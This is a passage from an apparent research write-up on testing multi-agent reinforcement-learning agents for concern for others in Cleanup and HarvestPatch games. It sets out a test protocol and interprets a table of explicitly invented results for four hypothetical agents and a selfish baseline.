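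The difference between the two games is small and may not be real. The Clean Up groups earned 4,173 on average at *s* = 0.29 and 4,613 at *s* = 0.25 (p = 0.06). The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.1, and with the more usual 0.05, both games would have had the same estimate. Each level had only five training runs.

The level helps researchers choose tests. Where it is low, cooperation that also lowers the agent's own reward is strong evidence of concern for others, but an agent that fails to cooperate may still have a fair amount of concern. Where it is close to 1, a failure to cooperate is more informative than cooperation. The estimates describe groups in which everyone shares equally, so they don't show how a single caring agent would behave among selfish ones.

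### A protocol for one agent

Suppose an agent has trained on both Cleanup and HarvestPatch, in versions with and without a beam and with others' earnings visible. We stop its learning and run the following tests.

1. Measure its competence in solo play, to find out whether it can do well for itself.
2. Record how many cells it cleans among the companions it trained with.
3. Place it among four strangers that follow a fixed schedule whatever it does, with the beam off and all players looking alike. Choose growth rates at which cleaning, and sparing last apples, cost a selfish agent more than they return.
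4. Repeat the Cleanup test with strangers that get no points for their apples.
5. Replace the agent with a selfish one trained for the same situation, and compare everyone's returns in Cleanup.
6. Let it play Dictate apples, with the other room occupied and then empty.

The table shows invented results for four agents and a selfish baseline.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Selfish baseline | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
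|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence alone, from 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Adjacent apples eaten in full patches | 95% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 90% |
| Adjacent last apples eaten | 85% | 15% | 80% | 12% | 82% |
| Cells cleaned, training companions | 40 | 110 | 105 | 5 | 110 |
| Cells cleaned, strangers | 30 | 100 | 35 | 5 | 110 |
| Cells cleaned, strangers who earn nothing | 30 | 35 | 35 | 5 | 110 |
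| Effect on the strangers' total return | 0 | +140 | +5 | +20 | +145 |
| Own return given up | 0 | 30 | 2 | 90 | 40 |
| Apples given of 20, room occupied / empty | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 14 | 0 / 0 |

Agent A's results support a prosocial disposition. It harvests freely but leaves the last apples unpicked. It cleans for strangers even though this leaves it worse off, but cleans little more than the selfish baseline when its cleaning benefits nobody. It also gives apples away only when somebody is there to receive them.

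Agent B cleans as much as agent A when it plays with its training companions, but as little as a selfish agent when it plays with strangers. Reciprocity, fines or a convention within its old group could explain this. Testing B with its old companions, once with the fining beam turned off and once with identities hidden, would show which explanation is right.

Agent C eats few last apples, but it eats few apples of any kind, and it gives as readily when the room is empty as when others are there. Its results are those of an unskilled agent. The strangers do slightly better with it than with the baseline because it leaves them its share of the harvest.

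Agent D would have the highest count of cleaned cells, but it keeps cleaning when nobody benefits, takes the last apples and gives nothing to others. Direct rewards for cleaning, like those Kramár and colleagues used, could produce an agent like this.

Results will often be mixed. An agent might match A in Cleanup and still eat the last apple in most patches. If it also strips patches when it plays alone, it probably hasn't learned that stripped patches die. If it looks after them when alone, its concern for others may be too weak to stop it from stripping shared patches, or may not extend to restraint.

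We can also use the replacement runs to estimate how much A values the strangers' apples. A gave up 30 apples so that the strangers could have 140 more, so it seems to value one of their apples at 30/140 = 0.21 of its own or more, assuming that it could predict the effect of its cleaning. Increasing the number of apples it must give up until it stops cleaning would give an upper limit. If A stopped when it had to give up 70 apples for the same benefit, the value would lie between 0.21 and 0.5. Seven selfish learners in Commons Harvest needed a value of about 0.4 to keep their orchard alive, so we still couldn't predict whether seven agents like A would manage it.
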